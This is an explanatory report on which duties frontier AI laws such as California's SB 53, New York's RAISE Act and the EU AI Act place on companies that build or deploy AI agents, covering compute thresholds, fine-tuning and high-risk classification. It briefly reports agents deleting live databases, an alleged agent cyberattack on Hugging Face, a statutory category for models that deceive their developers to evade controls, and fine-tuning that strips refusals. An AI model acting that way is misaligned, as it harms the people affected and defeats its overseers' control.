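# AI agent builders and deployers outside frontier AI laws: which duties apply and where none do

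## Companies that build on frontier models and the laws written for those who train them

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. California enacted the first American one, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act is far broader, but part of it places similar duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. GPAI is the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. These rules are meant to prevent catastrophes. SB 53, for instance, addresses incidents in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage.

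Most companies that sell or use AI never train a frontier model. They rent access to one, build software around it, and connect it to their own or their customers' systems. The resulting product can issue refunds, change records or restart servers. Frontier AI laws mostly don't apply to these companies, but other laws may, depending on what the product is for, who runs it and whom it affects. Determining a particular company's duties therefore requires checking several bodies of law.

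### From a trained model to a working agent

A newly trained language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn text into more text. It can draft an email but cannot send one by itself. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes today's agents as language models with memory and access to tools, which are functions the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself.

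The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and a working loop. It sends the model a goal and a list of available tools, the model replies with the name of a tool to use, and the scaffold runs that tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is done, the system reaches a limit or a person steps in. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions with limited human oversight. People disagree about which systems qualify. Under the working criteria in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, a product counted as an agent if it could make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools and change things with them, and handle vague instructions.

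An AI agent usually involves four parties. A developer trains the model. A builder makes an application or agent on top of it. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, connects the agent to its accounts and data. A user gives the agent a task.

One example is Breeze, an agent product from HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer records. Staufer and colleagues documented Breeze as it stood at the end of 2025. Suppose a furniture wholesaler signs up for it.

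OpenAI trained the underlying model. It chose the training data, shaped which requests the model refuses, and controls when a new version replaces the old one. It limits what the wholesaler does mostly by contract, through a usage policy that sets out what customers may and may not do with the model.

HubSpot wrote the scaffold. It supplies prompt templates with blanks for the customer to fill in, automatically selects the OpenAI model, adds a protective layer around the model, and mostly limits the agent to the customer's internal databases and business tools.

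The wholesaler fills in the blanks, sets permissions, and decides whether a person must approve the agent's actions. Approval is on by default. But the wholesaler can also have the agent start automatically, for example when a customer's record changes, and the agent can then work through its steps in the background without anyone approving them. This more or less removes the fourth link in the chain, the user who sets the task.

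Staufer and colleagues describe the deployed agent as a joint product of the platform and the business, in which neither fully controls or can see what the other contributed. HubSpot can't foresee every setting in which customers will run Breeze, and the wholesaler can't inspect the model. The chain can be shorter. OpenAI supplies both the model and the scaffold for ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. A bank that writes its own scaffold around a rented model is both builder and deployer.

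The companies that build and deploy agents matter a great deal for safety. According to Stein, the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the tools determine whether the misbehaviour does any harm. An agent that can only read and reason might mislead its user, but it can't wipe a database. Agents in commercial use have deleted live databases, and they could do so because someone had given them tools for irreversible actions. An agent's autonomy also depends partly on how its owner configures it. The same coding agent can stop for permission at each step or run through many steps from a single prompt.

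### Duties that follow training and duties that follow use

Lawmakers have used both training-based regulation, which imposes duties on whoever trains a model above a certain size, and use-based regulation, which imposes them on whoever offers or uses AI for a particular purpose, whichever model it runs on.

If the wholesaler repurposes its agent to rank job applicants, its duties may change a great deal under a use-based law, because hiring is the kind of purpose such laws single out. Its duties under a training-based law stay the same, since nobody has trained a model.

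The EU AI Act sets duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, with more where a model poses "systemic risk", and separate duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that covers listed sensitive uses and safety roles in regulated products. It has no separate category for agents. The European Commission, answering the question *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, explains that an agent will typically contain a GPAI model and, because it usually has an interface, will also count as an AI system. Both sets of duties can therefore apply to one product, though often to different companies. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

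American states have mostly kept the two approaches in separate statutes, which define "developer" and "deployer" differently. *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*, a review by the legislative tracker MultiState, found that small drafting choices determine whether a law covers a handful of frontier companies or nearly any business that meaningfully modifies an AI system. The original version of Colorado's SB 205 was broad, extending developers' duties to companies that intentionally and substantially modify someone else's system.

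The EU Act and California's SB 53 use "deploy" in different senses, so a compliance officer who applies one law's meaning to the other will misidentify the deployer. In the EU Act, the wholesaler is the deployer and HubSpot is the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. In SB 53, to "deploy" means to make a frontier model available to a third party, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so the company that deploys is OpenAI.

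### What a compute threshold measures

A training-compute threshold is a set number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By that rule, training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number, as the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* noted while the act was still a bill. A company that trains a model above the threshold in one of these laws is a frontier developer. The EU AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations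 poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, and the model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in that decision.

Frontier AI laws use training compute, counted in operations, as a threshold because it can be known in advance. Governments would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned and on which SB 53 draws, adds that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute and that outsiders who run or monitor data centres may be able to verify it. A high threshold also exempts almost everyone. SB 53's findings give "avoiding burdening smaller companies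 behind the frontier" as an aim, but acknowledge that those companies' models may one day need a law as well.

Those findings concern smaller companies that train models, so they have little bearing on a company that sells agents but trains no models. The definition of catastrophic risk is more relevant, but it only narrows the law, by excluding harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

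Compute has well-known weaknesses as a proxy for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists several, including that compute does not reflect how companies distribute and adopt a model. It recommends that lawmakers, if they use compute thresholds, treat them as an easy-to-apply first filter. LawAI, a legal research institute, preferred compute thresholds to developer-based ones, at least for the time being and in combination with other measures, but warned in 2025 that any fixed number would go out of date.

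In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June. An agent may therefore run on one of the best models in the world without that model being a covered model, meaning one whose developer has duties under a frontier AI law. A builder who assumes that the developer has filed safety documents should check which model it is using and which law, if any, covers it.

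A builder's own work adds little to the training compute that the thresholds count. Writing a scaffold or prompting a model adds none. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, in which 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models rather than adjusting weights. A scaffold can still make a model considerably more capable, for instance by letting it work longer on each problem. This uses more inference, the computing done when a model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists heavy use of inference among four known ways to get frontier-level abilities from a model below the threshold. It concludes that thresholds are useful for initial screening at the training stage but do not govern what happens afterwards.

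### How widely companies use agents

The number of companies using AI depends on what one counts, and official American surveys mostly count AI of any kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses were using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compares the Bureau's 18% for December with 78% from another survey of firms in November.

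Weighting explains part of that gap. The 78% gives large employers more weight, so it approximates the share of workers whose firm has adopted AI. When Census researchers weighted their own data by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the adoption rate rose from 18% to 32%, still less than half of 78%. The rest of the gap must come from what the surveys ask and whom they reach. The lower figures seem a safer guide to how many businesses are involved, though even they include businesses such as a shop that uses a chatbot to write adverts.

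McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the most recent broad survey covering agents, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and the people who answer its online survey may well be keener on AI than average, so these percentages are probably too high. The growth at large organisations and the gap between them and smaller ones are more believable. Shares within individual business functions are much lower. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, IDM's trade report on the same survey, gives 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management and 3% for manufacturing.

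Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. A company that makes an agent this way counts as a builder, even if it still thinks of itself as a customer.

None of these surveys records who made the agents, but a catalogue of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues gives a fair idea. Thirteen were business workflow platforms, many from companies such as Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and Zapier that are not known for training frontier models. Nearly all 30 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The catalogue leaves out specialised agents and is weighted towards big companies, so it misses most small builders.

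Stein examined 177,436 publicly available tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Their publishers include AI companies, but also the project-management firm Asana, Griffin Bank and many open-source programmers. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something in the outside world, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Stein could not see whether anyone ran the tools after downloading them. Software work accounts for 90% of downloads, so agents that move money or operate equipment are still a small share, though financial transactions are growing fast.

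### The checks, in order

The checks below apply to each company, not to the product, so HubSpot and the wholesaler can get different answers about the same agent. A company that is both builder and deployer has to go through the checks once for each role.

1. Has the company trained a model above the threshold in a frontier AI law, or done enough further training on someone else's model to count as a developer itself? A builder that only writes prompts and scaffolding can expect the answer to be no.
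2. If the agent reaches the EU market, does its intended purpose put it in the high-risk category? Intended purpose means the use for which the provider offers the system, judged by its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The high-risk requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Transparency rules for agents that interact with people or generate content have applied since August 2026, high-risk or not.
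3. Will the agent work inside power, water, transport or digital infrastructure? If so, it may be a safety component, a part that protects people or property or whose failure would endanger them. The operator may also be a critical entity, which is a formal designation under a separate EU directive.
4. Does a sector regulator, such as a banking or medical-device authority, already supervise the builder or the deployer? Its rules may cover the activity even if they never mention AI.
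5. Does the agent make or influence decisions about individual people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat?
6. What has the company agreed to by contract? The model supplier's usage policy binds the builder, the builder's terms bind the deployer, and for some agents these may be the only specific rules there are.

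## Checking whether a builder counts as a frontier developer

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). New York passed an earlier version in 2025, but the text that replaced it (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) repeats California's main definitions almost word for word, so a builder can mostly check itself against both laws at once.

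### The tests in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A company is a frontier developer if it has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A foundation model is one that was trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would fall outside both acts, however much computing went into it. Because the definition includes "initiated", a company whose training run is still under way counts if it intends to use enough computing power. The company doesn't have to release the model to count.

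Revenue then divides frontier developers into two tiers. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, from any line of business. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner. Revenue matters only for companies that have met the training test, so a bank with $50 billion in revenue that has never trained a model above the threshold is in neither tier.

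California's lawmakers narrowed the bill before it reached this version. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The two tiers owe the following.

| Duty | Who owes it | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
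|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report by the time a new or substantially modified frontier model goes out | All frontier developers | Release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions on use, contact details | Same |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing that one occurred, or of having facts that support a reasonable belief |
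| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes, with a good-faith exception | Same |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | Yes; large ones also need an anonymous internal channel | Not in the act |
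| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large only | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Same |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to the transparency report | Large only | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large only | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same, but the state office must agree to another schedule |
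| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large only | Not in the act | Renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The most demanding item is the frontier AI framework, a document that explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to them, secures unreleased weights, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. Neither act sets a standard for the framework, but once a company has published its framework, failing to follow it is a violation.

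The penalty clauses in both acts mention only large frontier developers. A small frontier developer that misses the 15-day deadline has broken California law, but the act provides no civil penalty for it. (Its safety staff can still sue if it retaliates against them.)

SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model or by tampering with or theft of its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent wiping a customer's live database would not normally meet this definition, so SB 53 would not require anyone to report it, including the company that trained the model.

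### Why calling a model through an interface is not enough

Most builders reach a model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to the model developer's computers and receives text back. These builders never hold or change the model's weights.

HubSpot did not train a model by writing the scaffold for Breeze, and it doesn't train one each time the agent calls OpenAI's model. If this is all HubSpot has done, it is not a frontier developer, so none of the duties in the table apply to it. The furniture wholesaler that switches the agent on is even further from being one. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine likewise concludes that, in New York, companies that only use, license, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, and that API access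 doesn't change this.

Some of SB 53's wording could still worry a careful builder. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a frontier model available for combination with other software, and HubSpot arguably does this whenever a customer runs Breeze on a frontier model. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) also advises companies that "develop or deploy" frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. Builders should check, but they can do so quickly. The duty to publish a report before deploying falls on "a frontier developer", so a company that deploys a frontier model without having trained one does not have to publish a report.

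The RAISE Act allows fines of $1,000 a day against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement. The sensible reading is that the drafters were careless with the phrase and that builders are safe, because the fine is for lacking a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires disclosures only from large frontier developers. The act never defines a large frontier model, though, and a company running an agent might well think that it operates one.

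Another clause in the RAISE Act may matter more to agent builders in practice. It preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that another person or company is responsible for a catastrophic harm. After a disaster involving an agent, the model's developer could blame whoever gave the agent its tools and permissions. A builder that had no duties under the act could still end up in the resulting lawsuit.

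A builder outside the frontier laws is still subject to other laws, and SB 53's duties add to those laws rather than replace them. California has already sued one frontier developer, OpenAI, under general law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack in July 2026 against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. No court has ruled on the allegations yet, but neither law requires the defendant to have trained a model. A builder that misled customers about its agent's safeguards could also face an unfair-competition claim.

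### When fine-tuning might count

It is harder to tell whether a builder counts as a frontier developer if it adjusts a model's weights through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. Because this is still training, the answer depends on whose computing operations count.

Suppose a company downloads a model that someone else trained with 2×10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. That is enough to fine-tune a model with a trillion weights on about 1.7 billion tokens, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. It adds only 0.005% to the computing used to train the original.

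SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The total is 2.0001×10^26 operations. If "preceding" models include other companies' models, the fine-tuned version is a frontier model. Whether the company that fine-tuned it is a frontier developer depends on a second definition, which can be read in two ways.

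On the cumulative reading, the company has trained a frontier model and is therefore a frontier developer. It has to publish a transparency report and meet the incident deadlines. If it has more than $500 million in revenue, it also needs a frontier AI framework.

On the own-compute reading, only the company's own operations count towards its status. The definition of a frontier developer, in the text AGORA reproduces, also has a condition about how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". The company has used 10^22 operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so on this reading it has no duties as a frontier developer.

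In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) thinks the statute seems to favour counting the computing used to train the base model, but he is uneasy about the consequences. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Airbnb might be unable to find out whether it had, and regulators would have the same difficulty, because Alibaba had not disclosed how much computing went into Qwen.

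However, Curl bases his argument on the definition of the model and doesn't discuss the clause about what the person has used. That clause seems to make the own-compute reading the stronger one. If only the cumulative total mattered, anyone who had trained a frontier model would already qualify, and the words "has used" would be redundant, a result courts generally try to avoid when reading statutes. The legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier also supports the own-compute reading.

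The case for the own-compute reading isn't conclusive. The clause refers back to the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and those include the rule on adding up training runs. The reading also produces an odd result when one company continues training another's model. If the first company uses 9×10^25 operations and the second uses 2×10^25 more, the finished model is over the 10^26 threshold, at 1.1×10^26. But neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, so there would be a frontier model with no frontier developer. Curl has a related worry about application companies, including Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. If the base model's compute doesn't count, they could fine-tune open-weight models and offer near-frontier capability with little oversight.

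SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model only if it took at least 3×10^25 operations. The company in the example would have fallen short by a factor of 3,000. SB 53 has no such threshold. Lawmakers may have wanted all fine-tuning to count, or they may never have meant to cover companies that fine-tune, so the earlier bill doesn't help much in interpreting SB 53.

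To fine-tune a model through an API, a builder uploads examples and starts the job, and the supplier runs it on its own computers. On the cumulative reading, one could argue that the builder "initiated the training" of a frontier model. Who ran the job doesn't matter on the own-compute reading, because fine-tuning it uses so little compute.

Distillation raises the opposite problem. It trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which can give the student much of the teacher's ability with far less computing. Curl suggests that officials may need to count the teacher's computing too, but admits that tracing it would be difficult.

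California could settle this by amending the definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes an official review of them, which took public comments until June 2026 and must produce recommendations by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The cumulative reading makes both difficult when nobody knows how much computing went into the base model. Curl would keep the cumulative count but limit frontier developers to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft but leave out Airbnb. He writes as if the department could update the definition itself, but under the statute it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

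New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording and so has the same ambiguity, but the state has a quicker way to resolve it. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to make implementing rules, which could presumably include a rule on fine-tuning.

In the meantime, a company that fine-tunes a model should record how many computing operations it used and which base model it started from. This matters most for large businesses outside the AI industry, because they could fall into the upper tier under the cumulative reading, and only that tier faces civil penalties.

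### The European Union's one-third test

The EU AI Act's duties for GPAI models fall on the provider, and a company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) address when this happens. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

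For a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, the line is therefore 10^25. Fine-tuning with 10^22 operations uses a thousandth of that. By the same rule of thumb as before, a builder would have to train a model with a trillion weights on roughly 1.7 trillion tokens to cross the line, and a company training at that scale would know it was doing so.

Freshfields, another law firm, gives fallback thresholds for modifiers who don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3×10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) if it is an ordinary GPAI model. For the 3×10^25 model, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk, the fallback is only a third of the threshold that would apply if the modifier knew the original figure, so it is worth asking the supplier. A run of 10^22 operations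 is below both fallbacks, though the lower one is only about three times as large.

Here is how the 10^22-operation job on the 2×10^26 model fares under each test.

| Test | What counts | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE, cumulative reading | Original run plus fine-tuning: 2.0001×10^26 | 10^26 | Frontier developer |
| SB 53 and RAISE, own-compute reading | Fine-tuning only: 10^22 | 10^26 | Not a frontier developer |
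| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning only: 10^22 | 3×10^25 | No new covered model |
| EU guidelines | Fine-tuning only: 10^22 | About 6.7×10^25 | Not a new model's provider |

A company that crosses the EU threshold has narrower obligations than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that they cover only the modification. If the original model had what the Act calls high-impact capabilities, the company must also notify the Commission within two weeks and state how much computing power it used.

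The one-third test applies only to companies that modify another provider's model. When OpenAI trains its own model further, the result is legally the same model, no matter how much computing power the training uses. The European Commission (2025) considers a model's life to start with the first large training run and include all later work that the provider does or commissions.

The amount of computing used is a crude measure of how much a modification matters. Brief fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests while using far less than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by kind instead. Insubstantial modifications would include system prompts, minor fine-tuning and connecting a model to a store of documents. Substantial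 ones would include heavier fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). This approach fits the danger better, but a company would have to judge whether its fine-tuning was "minor", whereas it can calculate whether it used a third of the original computing. The Commission's one-third figure is only indicative, so staying below it may not protect a builder that deliberately removes safeguards.

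### What reaches builders through their suppliers

A builder outside the frontier laws can still use any transparency report its supplier has to produce. The report gives the model's intended uses and any restrictions that apply to users generally. If the supplier is a large frontier developer, the report also summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. Someone planning an agent to run network equipment could check whether the developer had tested the model's hacking ability and whether it forbids using the model to run such equipment. The restrictions bind the builder only through its contract with the supplier. Many of the leading models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so neither act requires a report for them.

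SB 53 leaves larger gaps in what builders learn. A frontier AI framework has to cover ten topics, but how customers connect the model to tools isn't one of them. Incident reports go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law. If a model deceives its developer in a way that counts as a critical safety incident, the developer doesn't have to warn companies that have built agents on that model under SB 53. Those companies may see an anonymised summary in the state's annual report, first due in 2027. California also accepts incident reports from the public, so a builder that sees an agent do something alarming can choose to file one.

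The EU Act helps builders more. Article 53 requires GPAI providers to prepare documentation for companies that integrate their models into AI systems. The documentation should let those companies understand what the model can and cannot do, and help them meet their own obligations. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the acceptable use policy and the technical means needed to integrate the model. The duty covers GPAI models generally, whether or not they pose systemic risk, so a builder can ask for the documentation even when its supplier's model was trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

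The provider must also keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life, because the Commission regards the provider's later versions as the same model. A new version can change how an agent uses its tools even if the builder's code has not changed, so the builder should read the updated documents and test the agent again.

Providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk continuously, including while customers are using the model. They may sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The code suggests ways to assess and reduce risk, some of which concern agents. For example, a provider can offer other companies tools for reducing the model's risks, or support methods that make systems of many agents safer, such as identifying the model behind an agent and monitoring incidents. The commitments apply to the model's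 provider. A builder may get better tools as a result, but the code doesn't require it to use them.

### Federal proposals and pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt, or override, the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and the federal government. Within California, SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

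Each state can also designate a federal law or guidance document if its incident reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A frontier developer can then comply by following the federal rules, though New York still requires copies of the reports.

The federal proposals of 2026 include the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and a Senate draft. The important points for a builder are whom a bill binds and which state laws it displaces, and these may differ in scope. A bill might bind only the largest model developers and displace only state frontier laws. A company that only calls models through an API would then still have no duties under frontier laws, but it could lose access to the reports that developers publish under state law if the federal law didn't require something similar. A company that fine-tunes models would no longer face the uncertainty over SB 53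 if the federal definition was clearer.

A bill with a broader pre-emption clause could matter far more to builders, even if it placed no duties on them. If it displaced state AI laws in general, it could remove rules on hiring, lending or housing decisions that bind builders and deployers today. Someone checking a federal bill should therefore read the pre-emption clause as closely as the definition of a developer. Unless Congress acts, SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

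## Checking whether an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

A company that has never trained a model can still have heavy duties under the EU AI Act, because whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. Most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). To find out whether an agent is high-risk, its provider has to answer five questions in order.

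1. Is the product an AI system?
2. Which company is its provider?
3. What is its intended purpose?
4. Does that purpose bring it under Annex I, which lists EU laws on regulated products, or under one of the eight areas in Annex III?
5. If it comes under Annex III, does the exception in Article 6(3) take it out again?

The most detailed guidance on these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission was legally required to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's article *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. It published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by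 early December, so some details below may change.

Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers the draft a strong indication of the Commission's approach, and national regulators will probably follow it.

### AI system and provider

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A script that forwards every invoice to the same address falls outside the Act because it infers nothing. An agent that runs on a language model nearly always meets the definition.

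In the Breeze example, HubSpot is the provider and the furniture wholesaler is the deployer. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both, because the Act covers systems a company puts into service for its own use as well as those it sells.

Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU. The Act can also apply where people use a system's output in the EU.

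Providers must classify their own systems before release. Who checks the classification depends partly on who developed the underlying model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying GPAI model. ChatGPT Agent would therefore come under the AI Office. Breeze runs on another company's model, so a national authority would supervise it.

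### Intended purpose and the general-purpose agent

An agent's intended purpose depends on the provider's own documents and by definition excludes "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider could therefore try to keep any agent out of the high-risk category by never mentioning hiring or credit in those documents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the law as unsettled on whether authorities must accept the provider's description or can look at how people actually use the agent.

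If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, which makes the system high-risk. This applies in particular where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider if its examples or product positioning promote those uses. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, including contracts, usage policies and adverts.

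According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Harvey are automatically high-risk because people could use them for almost anything. Under paragraph 12 they are not, but their providers must take steps to keep them out of the high-risk category.

The same software can be high-risk or not depending on how its provider describes it. Suppose a provider advertises an office agent for "any task", and the agent can read email, open files and browse the web. If the provider never mentions recruitment, the agent is high-risk, because ranking job applicants is an obvious use. If the provider forbids recruitment in the terms of service but shows the agent shortlisting candidates in a product video, it is still high-risk. If the provider names and rules out the Annex III uses in every document, and nothing in the marketing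 contradicts this, the agent is not high-risk.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems but "not necessarily" high-risk. This holds for agents with a narrow purpose, such as keeping customer records up to date, and for general-purpose agents whose providers have consistently excluded high-risk uses. But under paragraph 12, an agent that its provider sells for any task is high-risk until the provider excludes high-risk uses.

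Gardhouse and colleagues accept this and welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity", but their summary is slightly stricter than the text. On their reading, a disclaimer fails if the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Under the draft itself, a disclaimer fails if the provider's overall presentation provides for or promotes such uses. Almost any capable agent could rank CVs, so very few disclaimers would pass the stricter test. Under the draft's wording, a disclaimer that is consistent with the provider's other materials should work.

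A court might not accept paragraph 12 in full. The Act ties intended purpose to the use "specified" in the provider's information, and a provider that never mentions hiring has arguably not specified it. Article 25 also refers to general-purpose AI systems that are not high-risk, so the legislators must have expected some to exist. The Commission could reply that a provider advertising an agent for any task has thereby specified hiring. That seems right for such an agent, but less convincing for a product sold for a broad but limited range of tasks, such as "business administration".

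Under paragraph 12, customers' actual use of an agent also doesn't affect its classification. If the provider's materials properly limit the agent's use, it stays outside the high-risk category even if hundreds of customers use it to screen job applicants. Those customers may instead become providers under Article 25. For most suppliers of general-purpose agents, rewriting their materials will be the cheapest response, so the rule may cover far fewer agents than its wording suggests.

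### Regulated products and the eight areas

An agent is high-risk under Annex I if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by the laws listed there, or a safety component of one. Second, those laws must require an outside body to check the product before it goes on sale (a third-party conformity assessment). Medical devices are probably the most likely case for an agent.

The European Union narrowed this category in the Digital Omnibus. A component now qualifies only if it has a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that only assists users, improves performance, automates work or controls quality does not qualify if it has no bearing on safety. An agent that books routine service visits for hospital scanners is probably outside the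 category, while one that sets the radiation dose is inside.

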